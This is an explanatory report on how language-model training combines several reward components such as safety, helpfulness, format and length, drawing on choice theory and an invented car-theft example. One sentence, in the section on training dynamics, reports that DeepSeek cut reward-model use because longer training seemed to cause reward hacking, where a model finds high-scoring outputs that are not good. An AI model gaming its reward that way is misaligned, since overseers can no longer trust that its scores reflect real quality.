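# How trained AI systems select outputs under several reward components

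## What does it mean for a trained model to choose under several rewards?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it further to give its answers particular qualities. A maths answer should be right, a chat answer should not help anyone build a bomb, and both should be readable and reasonably short. In much of this later training, a program scores the model's answers, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

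When each reward scores a different quality, the scores can rank answers differently, because one answer may be safer and another more useful. The trained model may then behave as though it discarded every answer below some level of safety and chose the most useful of the rest. Or it may behave as though it added the two scores together, so that enough usefulness makes up for a small lack of safety. Training can produce the second behavior even when the developer intended the first.

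### Policies, sampling and menus

Researchers use the word "policy" for the system that reinforcement learning trains. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible completions (output texts) given a prompt (the input text). The probability of output y for input x is usually written π(y | x). The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. Software generates an answer by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

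The menu for a model that generates text, meaning the set of outputs it chooses from, is every string of tokens it could produce. These strings are never listed for the model, and nearly all of them have negligible probability. In this setting, "the model prefers one answer to another" means only that it produces the first more often. Other settings have a short, explicit menu. For example, a researcher can put two options into the prompt and ask for one of them, or a program can collect sixteen outputs and keep the best. In this report, a selection rule describes which output a system produces from those available, given how each output scores.

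### Rewards and their components

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it earns more reward, a number that measures how desirable an action was. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F, which earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many attempts it might settle on the rule "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". The reward shaped this rule, but the rule's only input is the temperature.

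Language models fit this scheme with some changes, which Lambert describes. The prompt is the situation, the whole completion counts as one action, and there is usually a single reward for that completion. The policy also starts from a model that can already write, rather than from random behaviour, which is why people speak of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

A reward component is one of several separate scores that an output receives. Mathematical reasoning gives a clear set. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral describes four components that it used to train its first reasoning model:

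- Format. The response must mark off its reasoning with a pair of tags and put its final answer where a program can find it. If it fails, it gets 0 and no further grading; if it passes, it gets 0.1.
- Correctness. A rule-based checker compares the final answer with a reference answer, and a match adds 0.9.
- Length. As a response nears the maximum length, a penalty grows steadily from 0 to −0.1.
- Language. If the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in one language, the response gains another 0.1. Mistral added this after early runs produced mixtures of English, Chinese and Russian.

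Other developers combine similar rewards in different proportions. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gave accuracy and format equal weight when it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 reasoning model. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and caps the bonus for good format at 0.75, with the stated aim of putting correctness ahead of compliance with a template. But the format score also loses 0.75 if the model writes an imaginary user's next message. If the two scores are simply added, a correct answer with that fault and no bonus scores 0.25, while a wrong answer in perfect format scores 0.75. A reward formula can therefore conflict with its designer's stated priority even before training begins.

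Chat models are usually trained with rewards for safety and helpfulness. No program can check these qualities against a reference answer, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to supply the score. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained a separate reward model for each quality, because the two sometimes trade off and a single model can be less accurate when it has to score both. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the two-reward method used in GPT-5. One reward model scores safety from 0 (a severe or definite violation of the content policy) to 1 (full compliance), another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Both reward models take the prompt and the final response as input.

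One hard case is a request for the current, battery and circuit resistance needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from 25 metres away, which could come from someone who runs firework displays. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. An answer like GPT-5's can still earn a good helpfulness score, because the score counts useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as direct compliance. Safety and helpfulness are therefore less opposed as rewards than their names suggest.

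### How the scores change the model

The most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, it samples a group of outputs from the current policy (64 in that work, 16 for R1) and gives each a total reward. It then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and, in the original version, dividing by the group's standard deviation, which also affects how much each reward component counts. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that output and a negative one lowers it, with a limit on how far a single update can go. For example, if four outputs are scored only on format and correctness under Mistral's scheme, two might be correct (1.0 each), one wrong but properly formatted (0.1), and one unreadable (0). The average is 0.525, so the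 advantages before division are +0.475, +0.475, −0.425 and −0.525. The third output earned its format reward but still becomes less likely, because its total is below the group's average. If all four had scored 0.1, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

In this standard form the algorithm works from the totals. Nothing in the number 0.1 records that it came from format.

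The starting model also influences the result. Lambert gives the usual objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the known formula for the optimal policy in its derivation. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If β is 0.1 and one output's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e³, or about 20. Even a perfectly trained model can therefore favour the lower-reward output. If the starting model produced that output a hundred times as often as the other, the optimal policy still produces it about five times as often.

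In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is often weak. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 for R1, and Mistral dropped the penalty altogether. With β that small, the formula's optimum depends almost entirely on reward, but a real training run may end far from that optimum. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the reward models for general chat in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use seemed to lead to reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well without being good. A model's outputs therefore also depend on where it started and when its developers stopped training.

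### Where the components get combined

Liang and colleagues point out that, in general, no single policy maximises several rewards at once, so something has to settle the conflicts between them. This can happen in three places.

The reward formula is the most visible of the rules that shape a trained model's choices, because anyone with the code can read it exactly. A developer writes it before training starts to combine several scores into one number. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, reports that the common practice is to add up all the components and run the training algorithm GRPO on the sum.

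The policy also learns priorities that no one wrote down. These depend on the reward formula, the starting model, the training prompts and the outputs that happened to be sampled. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight on a length reward in one set of mathematics runs, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. The order in which scores rise during training doesn't reveal the finished model's priorities either, since a component can rise first merely because it is easy. Some training has no formula to compare with the behaviour. DeepSeek had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when it trained R1, but it assigned each general query to only one of them, so no response to such a query received both scores. If R1 trades helpfulness against safety in some regular way, that trade-off did not come from a formula that combined the two scores.

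A recent training method makes it hard to say what a model's "reward formula" is. Lambert describes this method, now used at several companies, in which developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate all of them. He counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The last place where selection can happen is after generation. A program samples several outputs, scores each one, discards some or ranks them, and passes on those it keeps. The options are now an actual list and the selection rule is explicit again, but the rule belongs to the program around the model. The model's own probabilities change only if someone trains it on the selected outputs. Rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the most basic method in this family, does this by filtering candidate completions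 with a reward model and fine-tuning on those that pass. DeepSeek built a training set of about 800,000 examples for R1 partly in this way.

Liang and colleagues' own method does not fit neatly into any of these categories. They train one sub-policy for each reward, plus one that captures failures of every kind, and mix the sub-policies' predictions at each token. A user can change the mixture without retraining. The mixture is an explicit rule for combining components, but it applies during generation, to probabilities rather than to the scores of finished answers.

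### A description of behaviour

The company releases the trained network without the reward models and checking scripts. The rewards only made some of the network's outputs more likely and others less likely. Like the thermostat, the network may contain nothing that corresponds to the reward or its components. For example, a model trained with Mistral's length penalty could write shorter answers because it learned not to check its work a third time, without keeping any internal count of tokens. Someone who saw only its answers might still accurately describe it as giving up a little correctness for brevity.

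Some models reason about a component in words. In the first stage of OpenAI's method, Yuan and colleagues train the model on worked examples that use the written safety policy to choose between a direct answer, a partial, high-level answer, and a refusal with alternatives. GPT-5's reasoning on the pyrotechnics request addresses whether the instructions would be too easy to act on. This is some evidence that safety is part of how that model works and not only a label observers apply to it. It is not evidence that the model computes a safety score and a helpfulness score and multiplies them. Saying that a system follows a safety cutoff or a weighted sum therefore claims only that the rule predicts its choices. Showing that something inside the system carries out the rule requires different evidence.

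### One menu and three rules

A small example shows that the choice of rule matters. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work, and there are three possible responses. Response A declines in one sentence. Response B describes well-known methods in general terms. Response C is fuller and more useful, but some of it is close to the limit of what is acceptable. The scores below are invented for illustration.

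| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

A rule that uses helpfulness only to break ties in safety selects A, which has the highest safety score. A rule that discards everything below 0.75 on safety and then takes the most helpful of what remains selects B, because C is discarded and B scores 0.4 on helpfulness to A's 0.1. A rule that adds the two scores with equal weight selects C, because its large lead in helpfulness outweighs its small deficit in safety.

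The scores are the same each time, yet every response is selected once. The cutoff matters as much as the type of rule. The second rule would select A with a cutoff of 0.85 and C with a cutoff of 0.65.

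## When is a threshold filter different from a single ordering?

Discarding unsafe outputs and then taking the most helpful one often produces the same choices as ranking every output on one scale. If the safety cutoff is fixed, some single ranking would always pick the same outputs, so no record of choices could distinguish the two procedures. But if the cutoff changes depending on which outputs are available, the filter can make choices that no single ranking allows. Economists and psychologists worked this out for human choices, but their definitions apply to any system that chooses from sets of options, because they refer only to which option is chosen from each set.

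The car-theft example shows most of the difference between a threshold filter and a single ordering. Response A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness, B scores 0.8 and 0.4, and C scores 0.7 and 0.9.

### Choice functions and property alpha

*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) defines a choice function as a rule that picks exactly one option from every non-empty menu drawn from a fixed set. This includes menus the chooser never faces. With three responses, the only menus with more than one option are the three pairs and the full set. Each pair allows two choices and the full set allows three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions.

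A single ordering ranks all the options. It is complete, meaning that it compares any two of them, and transitive, meaning that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. A chooser follows the ordering by taking the highest-ranked option on each menu. Saying that a system chooses this way is a strong claim, because most choice functions don't come from a single ordering. Three options have six possible rankings (leaving ties aside), so only 6 of the 24 choice functions do. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 do.

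One test is the economist Amartya Sen's property alpha, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu still be chosen after some of the rejected options are removed. Vázquez Corte (2016), in *A Model of Choice with Minimal Compromise*, writes c(A) for what the chooser picks from menu A. In this notation, if x is in c(A) and also belongs to a smaller menu B inside A, then x must be in c(B). Manzini and Mariotti call the condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives" and note that, for finitely many options, a choice function satisfies it exactly when a single ordering accounts for the choices.

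Choosing by a single ranking satisfies alpha, because the top option stays at the top when others are removed. Conversely, any chooser that satisfies alpha follows a single ranking. Suppose its choices from pairs ran in a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. Whichever option it chose from all three would lose to one of the others in a pair, which violates alpha. So alpha rules out cycles, and the choices from pairs form a ranking. Alpha also requires the option chosen from any larger menu to win all its pairs there, so the choice is always the highest-ranked option on the menu.

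A policy that samples its outputs won't always make the same choice from the same options. Tversky (1969) dealt with this problem in human subjects in *Intransitivity of Preferences* by defining a person as preferring x to y if they choose x over y more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on these majority preferences, so occasional inconsistency doesn't violate it.

### Four rules and what they trade off

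Write s for an output's safety score and h for its helpfulness score. The rules that matter most here are:

- Weighted sum. Give each output the score w × s + h, where w is a fixed weight, and take the highest.
- Lexicographic order. Take the output with the highest s, and use h only to separate outputs whose s is exactly equal.
- Fixed threshold. Discard every output with s below a set cutoff, then take the highest h among the rest.
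- Relative threshold. Find the highest s on the menu, discard every output that falls more than a set margin below it, then take the highest h among the rest.

The weighted sum is compensatory because enough helpfulness makes up for any shortfall in safety. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) describes the lexicographic order as noncompensatory because superiority on a less important attribute can never offset inferiority on a more important one. The problem the paper identifies is that an option that is very slightly worse on the first attribute loses however much better it is on the second.

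The two threshold rules are only partly noncompensatory. No amount of helpfulness can make up for safety below the cutoff. Above the cutoff, safety no longer counts, so a slightly more helpful output ranks higher even if it is much less safe. A weighted sum would still lower that output's score for being less safe.

### A fixed cutoff gives a ranking

With a safety cutoff of 0.75, the filter discards C whenever A or B is available, and it selects B over A because B is more helpful. Its choices follow the ranking B, A, C, so removing a rejected response never changes the result.

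The same construction works for any fixed cutoff. Every output that passes ranks above every output that fails, and the passing outputs are ranked by helpfulness. A single score can express this ordering. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, adding 2 to the helpfulness of each passing output gives B 2.4, A 2.1 and C 0.9.

The ranking also needs to include failing outputs, because a menu might contain nothing that passes. If C is the only response available, the filter alone discards it and returns nothing. A developer can let the rule fall back on the most helpful failing output or on the safest one, and either choice ranks the failing outputs below the passing ones. A developer can also include a stock refusal on every menu, which then has scores and a rank like any other output.

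So a fixed-threshold filter is a single ordering in the same sense as a weighted sum, but no weighted sum of the two scores produces the same ordering. To rank B above A, the weight on safety, w, must be below 3, since B's lead of 0.3 in helpfulness has to exceed w times its deficit of 0.1 in safety. To rank B above C, w must be above 5, so no weight ranks B above both. From the full menu, the sum selects C when w is below 4 and A when w is above 4. B is never selected because an even average of A's and C's scores has the same safety as B, 0.8, and higher helpfulness, 0.5 compared with 0.4. A developer who wants the middle response in a case like this can't get it by adjusting the weight.

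### A cutoff that moves with the menu

Now let the rule keep every response within 0.15 of the safest one available and take the most helpful of those.

| Menu | Cutoff | Responses kept | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.75 | A, B | B |
| B, C | 0.65 | B, C | C |
| A, C | 0.75 | A | A |
| A, B, C | 0.75 | A, B | B |

The rule selects B over A, C over B, and A over C. When all three are available, it selects B. If A is removed, it selects C instead, even though nothing about B or C has changed. This happens because A, though rejected, sets the threshold that excludes C. The switch violates alpha, and no single ordering can reproduce the table.

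The cycle occurs because closeness isn't transitive. A is within 0.15 of B, and B is within 0.15 of C, but A is not within 0.15 of C. Being on the same side of a fixed cutoff of 0.75, by contrast, is transitive. Both filters have two stages, so the number of stages doesn't explain the difference.

Tversky described the pairwise version of this rule and called it a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who thinks intelligence is much more important than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer hires the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Three applicants spaced like A, B and C produce the same cycle. Tversky reported such cycles in people choosing between gambles, though Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted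 by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that his statistical analysis left the finding open to dispute.

The employer's reasoning applies well to a learned safety score, which is also noisy. Someone who wants to ignore small differences without creating cycles can sort the scores into fixed bands and treat outputs in the same band as equal. If one band runs from 0.75 to 0.9 and the next is below it, A and B tie on safety, C comes lower, and the ranking is again B, A, C. The drawback is that the band edges are arbitrary. Scores of 0.74 and 0.76 fall into different bands even though the score may not be accurate enough to separate them.

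### The theory of shortlists

The lexicographic semiorder compares two options at a time, so when its comparisons of three options form a cycle, it doesn't determine which of the three to choose. Manzini and Mariotti's rational shortlist method adds a rule for choosing from the whole menu. The chooser has two criteria, each of which ranks some pairs of options. It removes every option that another option on the menu beats on the first criterion, then applies the second criterion to those that remain. The criteria and their order are the same for every menu. The relative threshold is a case of this method, with "safer by more than 0.15" as the first criterion and "more helpful" as the second. One of Manzini and Mariotti's examples is a cautious investor who drops portfolios that are too risky relative to the others on offer and ranks the rest by expected return.

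Their main theorem is that a choice function comes from some rational shortlist method if and only if it meets two conditions, Expansion and Weak WARP. Expansion requires that a chooser that takes an option from each of two menus also takes it from the two menus combined. Weak WARP relaxes the economist Paul Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference. Samuelson's axiom forbids a chooser to take x from one menu and y from another when both menus contain x and y. Weak WARP allows one such switch as the menu grows, but not a switch back. If the chooser takes x from the pair x and y, and also from some larger menu, it may not take y from any menu that includes the pair and lies within the larger menu.

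Under the relative threshold, the choice between two responses can switch only once as the menu grows. C beats B when they are the only two responses, and adding A makes B the choice. Adding a fourth response, D, can raise the highest safety score on the menu or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, so C remains excluded.

The theorem doesn't show that a chooser who meets both conditions is using a safety margin. The first criterion could be any relation that never has two options beating each other. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, work through a dataset with exactly the pattern in the table above and count 12 pairs of criteria that reproduce it. Only one pair uses transitive relations in both stages, and it matches the relative threshold: A eliminates C, and then C, B and A rank in that order. They also show that a chooser with limited attention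 could produce the same choices. Such a chooser might have one stable ranking, B above A above C, and fail to notice B when only B and C are present. A failure of alpha is therefore good evidence against a single ordering applied to everything on the menu, and much weaker evidence for any particular filter. (Most of the human subjects in their data did fit a single ordering.)

Manzini and Mariotti prove that no fixed sequence of criteria, however long, can lead a chooser to take B over A and B over C but A when all three are available. B beats each rival on the first criterion that separates the two, so nothing can eliminate B from the full menu. Of the 24 choice functions on three options, 6 come from a single ordering, 6 contain a cycle that a shortlist can explain, and the other 12 are of the kind that no sequence can produce.

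A simple filter that keeps the two safest responses, whatever their scores, and then selects the more helpful one does produce this pattern. It keeps both responses in any pair, so C beats A and C beats B. With all three present, it discards C and selects B. Unlike "keep what is within 0.15 of the best", this rule falls outside the shortlist method, because whether C survives depends on how many other responses there are as well as on how they compare with C.

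### Gentler rejection

The shortlist method removes every option that another option beats. *Choice by Rejection* (Bhardwaj and Manocha, 2021) studies a milder first stage, which removes an option only if another option on the menu beats it and it beats none of them. One of the paper's examples is a journal editor who rejects only the clearly weakest submissions and sends the rest to reviewers. The milder rule allows two switches, one more than the shortlist method.

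In the car-theft example, the first criterion is again "safer by more than 0.15." Given only B and C, the rule selects C, because neither beats the other on safety and C is more helpful. When A is added, A beats C on safety and C beats nothing, so the rule rejects C and selects B. If a response D with a safety score of 0.5 is then added, C beats it by 0.2 and no longer counts as one of the worst. The rule now rejects only D, and C wins on helpfulness. A developer who screens outputs by removing "the worst of the batch" could therefore find that adding a plainly unsafe response lets a borderline one back in.

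Menu dependence can also occur without a cycle when a rule can return several acceptable options. In Vázquez Corte's model, the chooser collects the options that tie for best on one ranking, and then a second ranking vetoes the worst of them. Suppose x, y and z tie on the first ranking, and the second ranks them x, y, z from best to worst. When all three are available, the veto removes z and leaves x and y acceptable. When only x and y are available, it removes y. Alpha fails because y is acceptable on the larger menu but not on the smaller one. The choices from pairs still follow an ordinary ranking, so comparing two options at a time would not reveal the menu dependence.

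### Elimination by aspects and satisficing

Tversky returned to elimination in 1972 with a model that uses as many criteria as the choice requires. The BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Elimination by aspects* illustrates it with a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach, then by guest reviews, until one hotel remains. If the cutoffs and their order are fixed, and the traveller skips any cutoff that every remaining hotel fails, the procedure ranks hotels lexicographically by which cutoffs they pass. This is a single ordering for the same reason that one fixed cutoff is.

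Tversky's own version picks each aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked. The model therefore gives each option a probability, as a language model's policy does. Each possible sequence of aspects corresponds to one ordering, so the process amounts to drawing an ordering at random and following it. Its choices can vary from one occasion to the next without a cutoff that changes with the available options.

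Satisficing also uses a threshold, but it doesn't then compare the options that pass. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon questioned the assumption that people have stable preferences and the computing skill to find the best option. He proposed that people instead set an aspiration level, the minimum they consider satisfactory, and stop searching at the first option that reaches it. With an aspiration level of 0.75 for safety, a satisficer takes whichever of A and B it finds first, without comparing their helpfulness.

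If the options always come up in the same order and the level is fixed, satisficing gives a single ordering too, with satisfactory options ranked by when they come up. If the order varies, so do the choices. If the level depends on the other options on the menu, the problems of the relative threshold can return. *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference* (Freer and Martinelli, 2021) formalises "good enough" differently, as choosing one of the k best options on the menu. This standard is relative by definition, since an option among the two best of three may not be among the two best of ten.

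### An ordering that no score can represent

The lexicographic order is complete and transitive, so it is a single ordering and satisfies alpha. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when both components vary continuously, no formula can assign outputs numbers that reproduce the ranking.

Suppose a formula could combine safety and helpfulness scores, each anywhere between 0 and 1, into a single number that ranks outputs by safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. At each safety level, an output with helpfulness 1 would get a higher number than an output with helpfulness 0, so each level would span an interval of numbers. The interval for a higher safety level would lie entirely above the interval for a lower one, so no two intervals would overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each safety level would have a fraction that no other level shares. But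 there are more real numbers between 0 and 1, and therefore more safety levels, than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

The obstacle disappears when safety has finitely many levels, even if helpfulness stays continuous. More generally, Tversky notes that transitivity guarantees a numerical scale when there are finitely or countably many options. If safety comes in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, the score 11 × safety + helpfulness gives the lexicographic order, because one step of safety adds 1.1 and helpfulness adds at most 1. A scores 10.0, B 9.2 and C 8.6. With steps of 0.001, the weight on safety would have to exceed 1,000.

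Computers store scores to finite precision, so a lexicographic reward can be written as a number despite Debreu's result. The practical difficulty is with marginal differences, as Goswami and colleagues note. A reward model that outputs many decimal places almost never gives two outputs exactly the same safety score, so a strict lexicographic rule would almost never take helpfulness into account. The rule makes sense with a checker that returns only right or wrong, because ties are common. Mistral's reward for mathematics is a plain sum, but it is lexicographic in correctness. A properly formatted correct answer gets at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so length and language only decide between answers that are equally right or wrong.

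### Veto and menu dependence

Asking whether a system "filters or ranks" therefore combines two separate questions. The first is whether failing on one component rules out an output regardless of its scores on the others. The second is whether the choice between two outputs depends on which other outputs are available.

| Rule | Can safety veto an output? | Does the choice depend on the rest of the menu? |
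|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Only if its weight outweighs the whole range of helpfulness | No |
| Lexicographic order | Yes, for any deficit | No |
| Fixed threshold | Yes, below the cutoff | No |
| Relative threshold | Yes, beyond the margin | Yes |
| Weighted sum of rescaled scores | Only if its weight outweighs the whole range of helpfulness | Yes |

A rule of the kind in the last row can depend on the menu even when safety has no veto. Suppose the rule rescales each component so that the worst output on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the results with a weight of 0.9 on safety and 1 on helpfulness. When the menu is A and C, A totals 0.9 from safety and C totals 1 from helpfulness, so C wins despite being less safe. Suppose a third response is then added, with safety 0.7 and helpfulness 0. A's helpfulness of 0.1 is no longer the lowest, so it rescales to about 0.11 instead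 of 0. This raises A's total to about 1.01 while C's stays at 1, so A now wins.

A reward that scores each output without reference to the others always defines a single ordering, whether it adds the components, multiplies them or applies a cutoff. If a model trained on such a reward violates alpha, the cause must be something other than faithfully maximising the reward, such as the training algorithm, the starting model or the way the options appear in the prompt.

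## How do reward formulas combine several scores?

Most language-model training uses a formula to combine each output's safety and helpfulness scores into the single number that training will raise, though some algorithms keep the scores separate throughout. The common formulas each fit on one line, but they produce different rankings even for the three responses to the car-theft question. In the table, s is safety and h is helpfulness. The weights and the 0.75 cutoff were chosen for this example and do not come from a real system.

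| Formula | Score | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.8s + 0.2h | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | A and C tie |
| Product | s × h | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.63 | C |
| Gate | h if s is at least 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | B |
| Switch | h if s is at least 0.75, otherwise s | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | C |
| Chebyshev distance (lowest wins) | the larger of 5 × (0.9 − s) and 0.9 − h | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |

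The gate and the switch have the same cutoff and differ only in the reward they give a failing response. This difference changes the choice from B to C.

### Weighted sums and the middle response

No weighted sum selects B. If the two weights add up to 1, A and C tie at 0.74 when safety has a weight of 0.8, and even there B scores only 0.72. A higher weight on safety selects A and a lower one selects C.

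B is still Pareto-optimal, which means that no other output dominates it. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) gives the standard definition of Pareto dominance, which we can apply to outputs. Under this definition, one output dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The Pareto-optimal outputs form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all on it, since each step from A to C loses safety and gains helpfulness.

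On a graph with safety on one axis and helpfulness on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means pushing this line outward until it touches the last available output. The line from A to C passes through helpfulness 0.5 at safety 0.8. B has a helpfulness of only 0.4 there, so it sits in a dent, and a line pushed outward always passes B while A or C is still ahead. If B had a helpfulness of 0.6, it would lie beyond the line from A to C, and a weight of 0.8 would select it. A region of the front with a dent like B's is called non-convex, and weighted sums can select outputs only from the convex parts.

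Dornheim lists, among other practical consequences, that balanced solutions go missing and that a small change in the weights can cause a huge change in behaviour. Both happen here. With a weight of 0.79 on safety the sum selects C, and with 0.81 it selects A. It is hard to say how much this affects language-model training, because the shape of the front is usually unknown beforehand. A model can write many responses with scores between those of A and C, and some may lie beyond the straight line joining the two, where a weighted sum could select them.

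### Distance to an ideal point

One remedy is to measure how far each output falls short of an ideal. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé multiply the shortfall on each component by that component's weight and keep only the largest result, called the weighted Chebyshev distance. They then select the output with the smallest distance.

Suppose the ideal combines the best safety and helpfulness scores among the three responses, both 0.9, and safety counts five times as much as helpfulness. A response's distance from the ideal is its larger weighted shortfall. A has no safety shortfall and a helpfulness shortfall of 0.8, so its distance is 0.8. B's weighted shortfalls are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, so its distance is 0.5. C falls short only on safety, by 0.2, so its distance is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. B has the smallest distance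 and wins, and the result is the same for any ratio of safety weight to helpfulness weight between 2.5 and 8.

The selected output depends on the ideal point as well as the weights. If the developer sets the ideal point at 1 for both scores, a weight ratio of 5 to 1 selects A, and only a ratio between 2 to 1 and 4.5 to 1 selects B.

Van Moffaert and colleagues compared the two formulas on small simulated tasks with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of expected rewards for each action in each situation. In one task, a submarine looks for treasure, and the richer treasures take longer to reach. The task's Pareto front is non-convex throughout. They ran each formula over a range of weights and measured the area of the graph that the resulting policies dominate, where more is better. The Chebyshev formula averaged 938 and the weighted sum 762. The Chebyshev formula also did clearly better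 on a second task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley. These are toy problems, so the results are weak evidence of how the formula would behave with a language model.

This formula also has a weakness, because it counts only the worst shortfall. A response with safety 0.8 and helpfulness 0.6 dominates B, but the two tie because both have a distance of 0.5.

The ideal can also move. In Van Moffaert and colleagues' version, it is the best value seen so far on each component plus a small constant, so the score of an unchanged option shifts during training. If a developer instead computed the ideal from each menu, the ranking of two responses could depend on which others were available. For example, removing C, a rejected response, lowers the best available helpfulness to 0.4. A's distance then falls to 0.3 while B's stays at 0.5, so the rule selects A instead of B, which violates property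 alpha. If the ideal is held fixed, the Chebyshev formula defines a single ordering, as the other formulas do.

### Products

The best-known reward formula that multiplies scores is OpenAI's safe-completion reward, r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety. Yuan and colleagues explain that a truly unsafe response has s = 0 and so gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe but unhelpful response gets little. Their stated aim is to "maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints".

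Only a safety score of zero cancels the reward entirely. Borderline and low-severity violations get intermediate scores, which helpfulness can offset. A response with s = 0.5 and h = 0.9 earns 0.45, more than a fully compliant response with h = 0.4. Yuan and colleagues describe the graded penalty as intentional, and it fits their finding that the remaining failures were less severe. But it means that the reward doesn't treat safety as a constraint with a cutoff.

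Because the reward is a product, a zero for either helpfulness or safety makes it zero. A harmless response with h = 0 gets the same reward as a detailed bomb recipe. The design therefore depends on how highly the helpfulness model scores good refusals. If it scored them near zero, the product would reward refusals little more than violations.

Rescaling or shifting a score also affects products and weighted sums differently. Doubling every helpfulness score can change the ranking by weighted sum but not by product, while adding 1 to every helpfulness score can change only the ranking by product. In the example above, adding 1 would give the borderline response a product of 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 and the compliant one 1.4, so the compliant response would win.

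Unlike a weighted sum, a product can select some outputs that lie in a dent in the trade-off frontier, because its lines of equal score are curved. The plain product doesn't select B, but raising safety to any power between about 6.1 and 11.7 before multiplying does. With the eighth power, B scores highest at 0.067, compared with 0.043 for A and 0.052 for C.

There is fairly good evidence that safe-completion training works, but it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores helped. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and about equally safe on the rest. But the two kinds of safety training used different worked examples as well as different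 rewards. The graders also marked each response as safe or unsafe and counted helpfulness only among the safe ones, which is closer to a cutoff than to a product, so a gated reward might have done equally well.

### Gates and fixed penalties

A gated reward counts one component only if another reaches a threshold. For example, developers can reward brevity only when an answer is correct. With safety as the gate and a cutoff of 0.75, the formula selects B, as the fixed-threshold filter did. The formula gives every failing response the same reward, so it doesn't reward the model for making an unsafe response slightly less unsafe.

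Dornheim points out that any formula other than a weighted sum generally gives different results when applied to each output than when applied to averages. Suppose a policy writes A half the time and C half the time, so its average safety is 0.8 and its average helpfulness is 0.5. If a gate applies to these averages, the policy passes and receives a reward of 0.5, more than B's 0.4, although half of its responses fail the cutoff. If the gate applies to each response, A receives 0.1 and C receives 0, for an average of 0.05. The rewards described here score each response separately, so a policy can't offset its unsafe answers with very safe ones elsewhere.

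*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate gate to train search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. A judge model labels each answer to a harmful request safe or unsafe and grades the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A correctly formatted safe answer earns its grade, and a correctly formatted unsafe one earns −1.5. Incorrect formatting removes any positive credit and subtracts 0.1, so a safe answer gets −0.1 and an unsafe one −1.6. The reward therefore prioritises safety, then format, then helpfulness. It would favour C if the judge labelled all three car-theft responses safe, or B if the judge labelled C unsafe.

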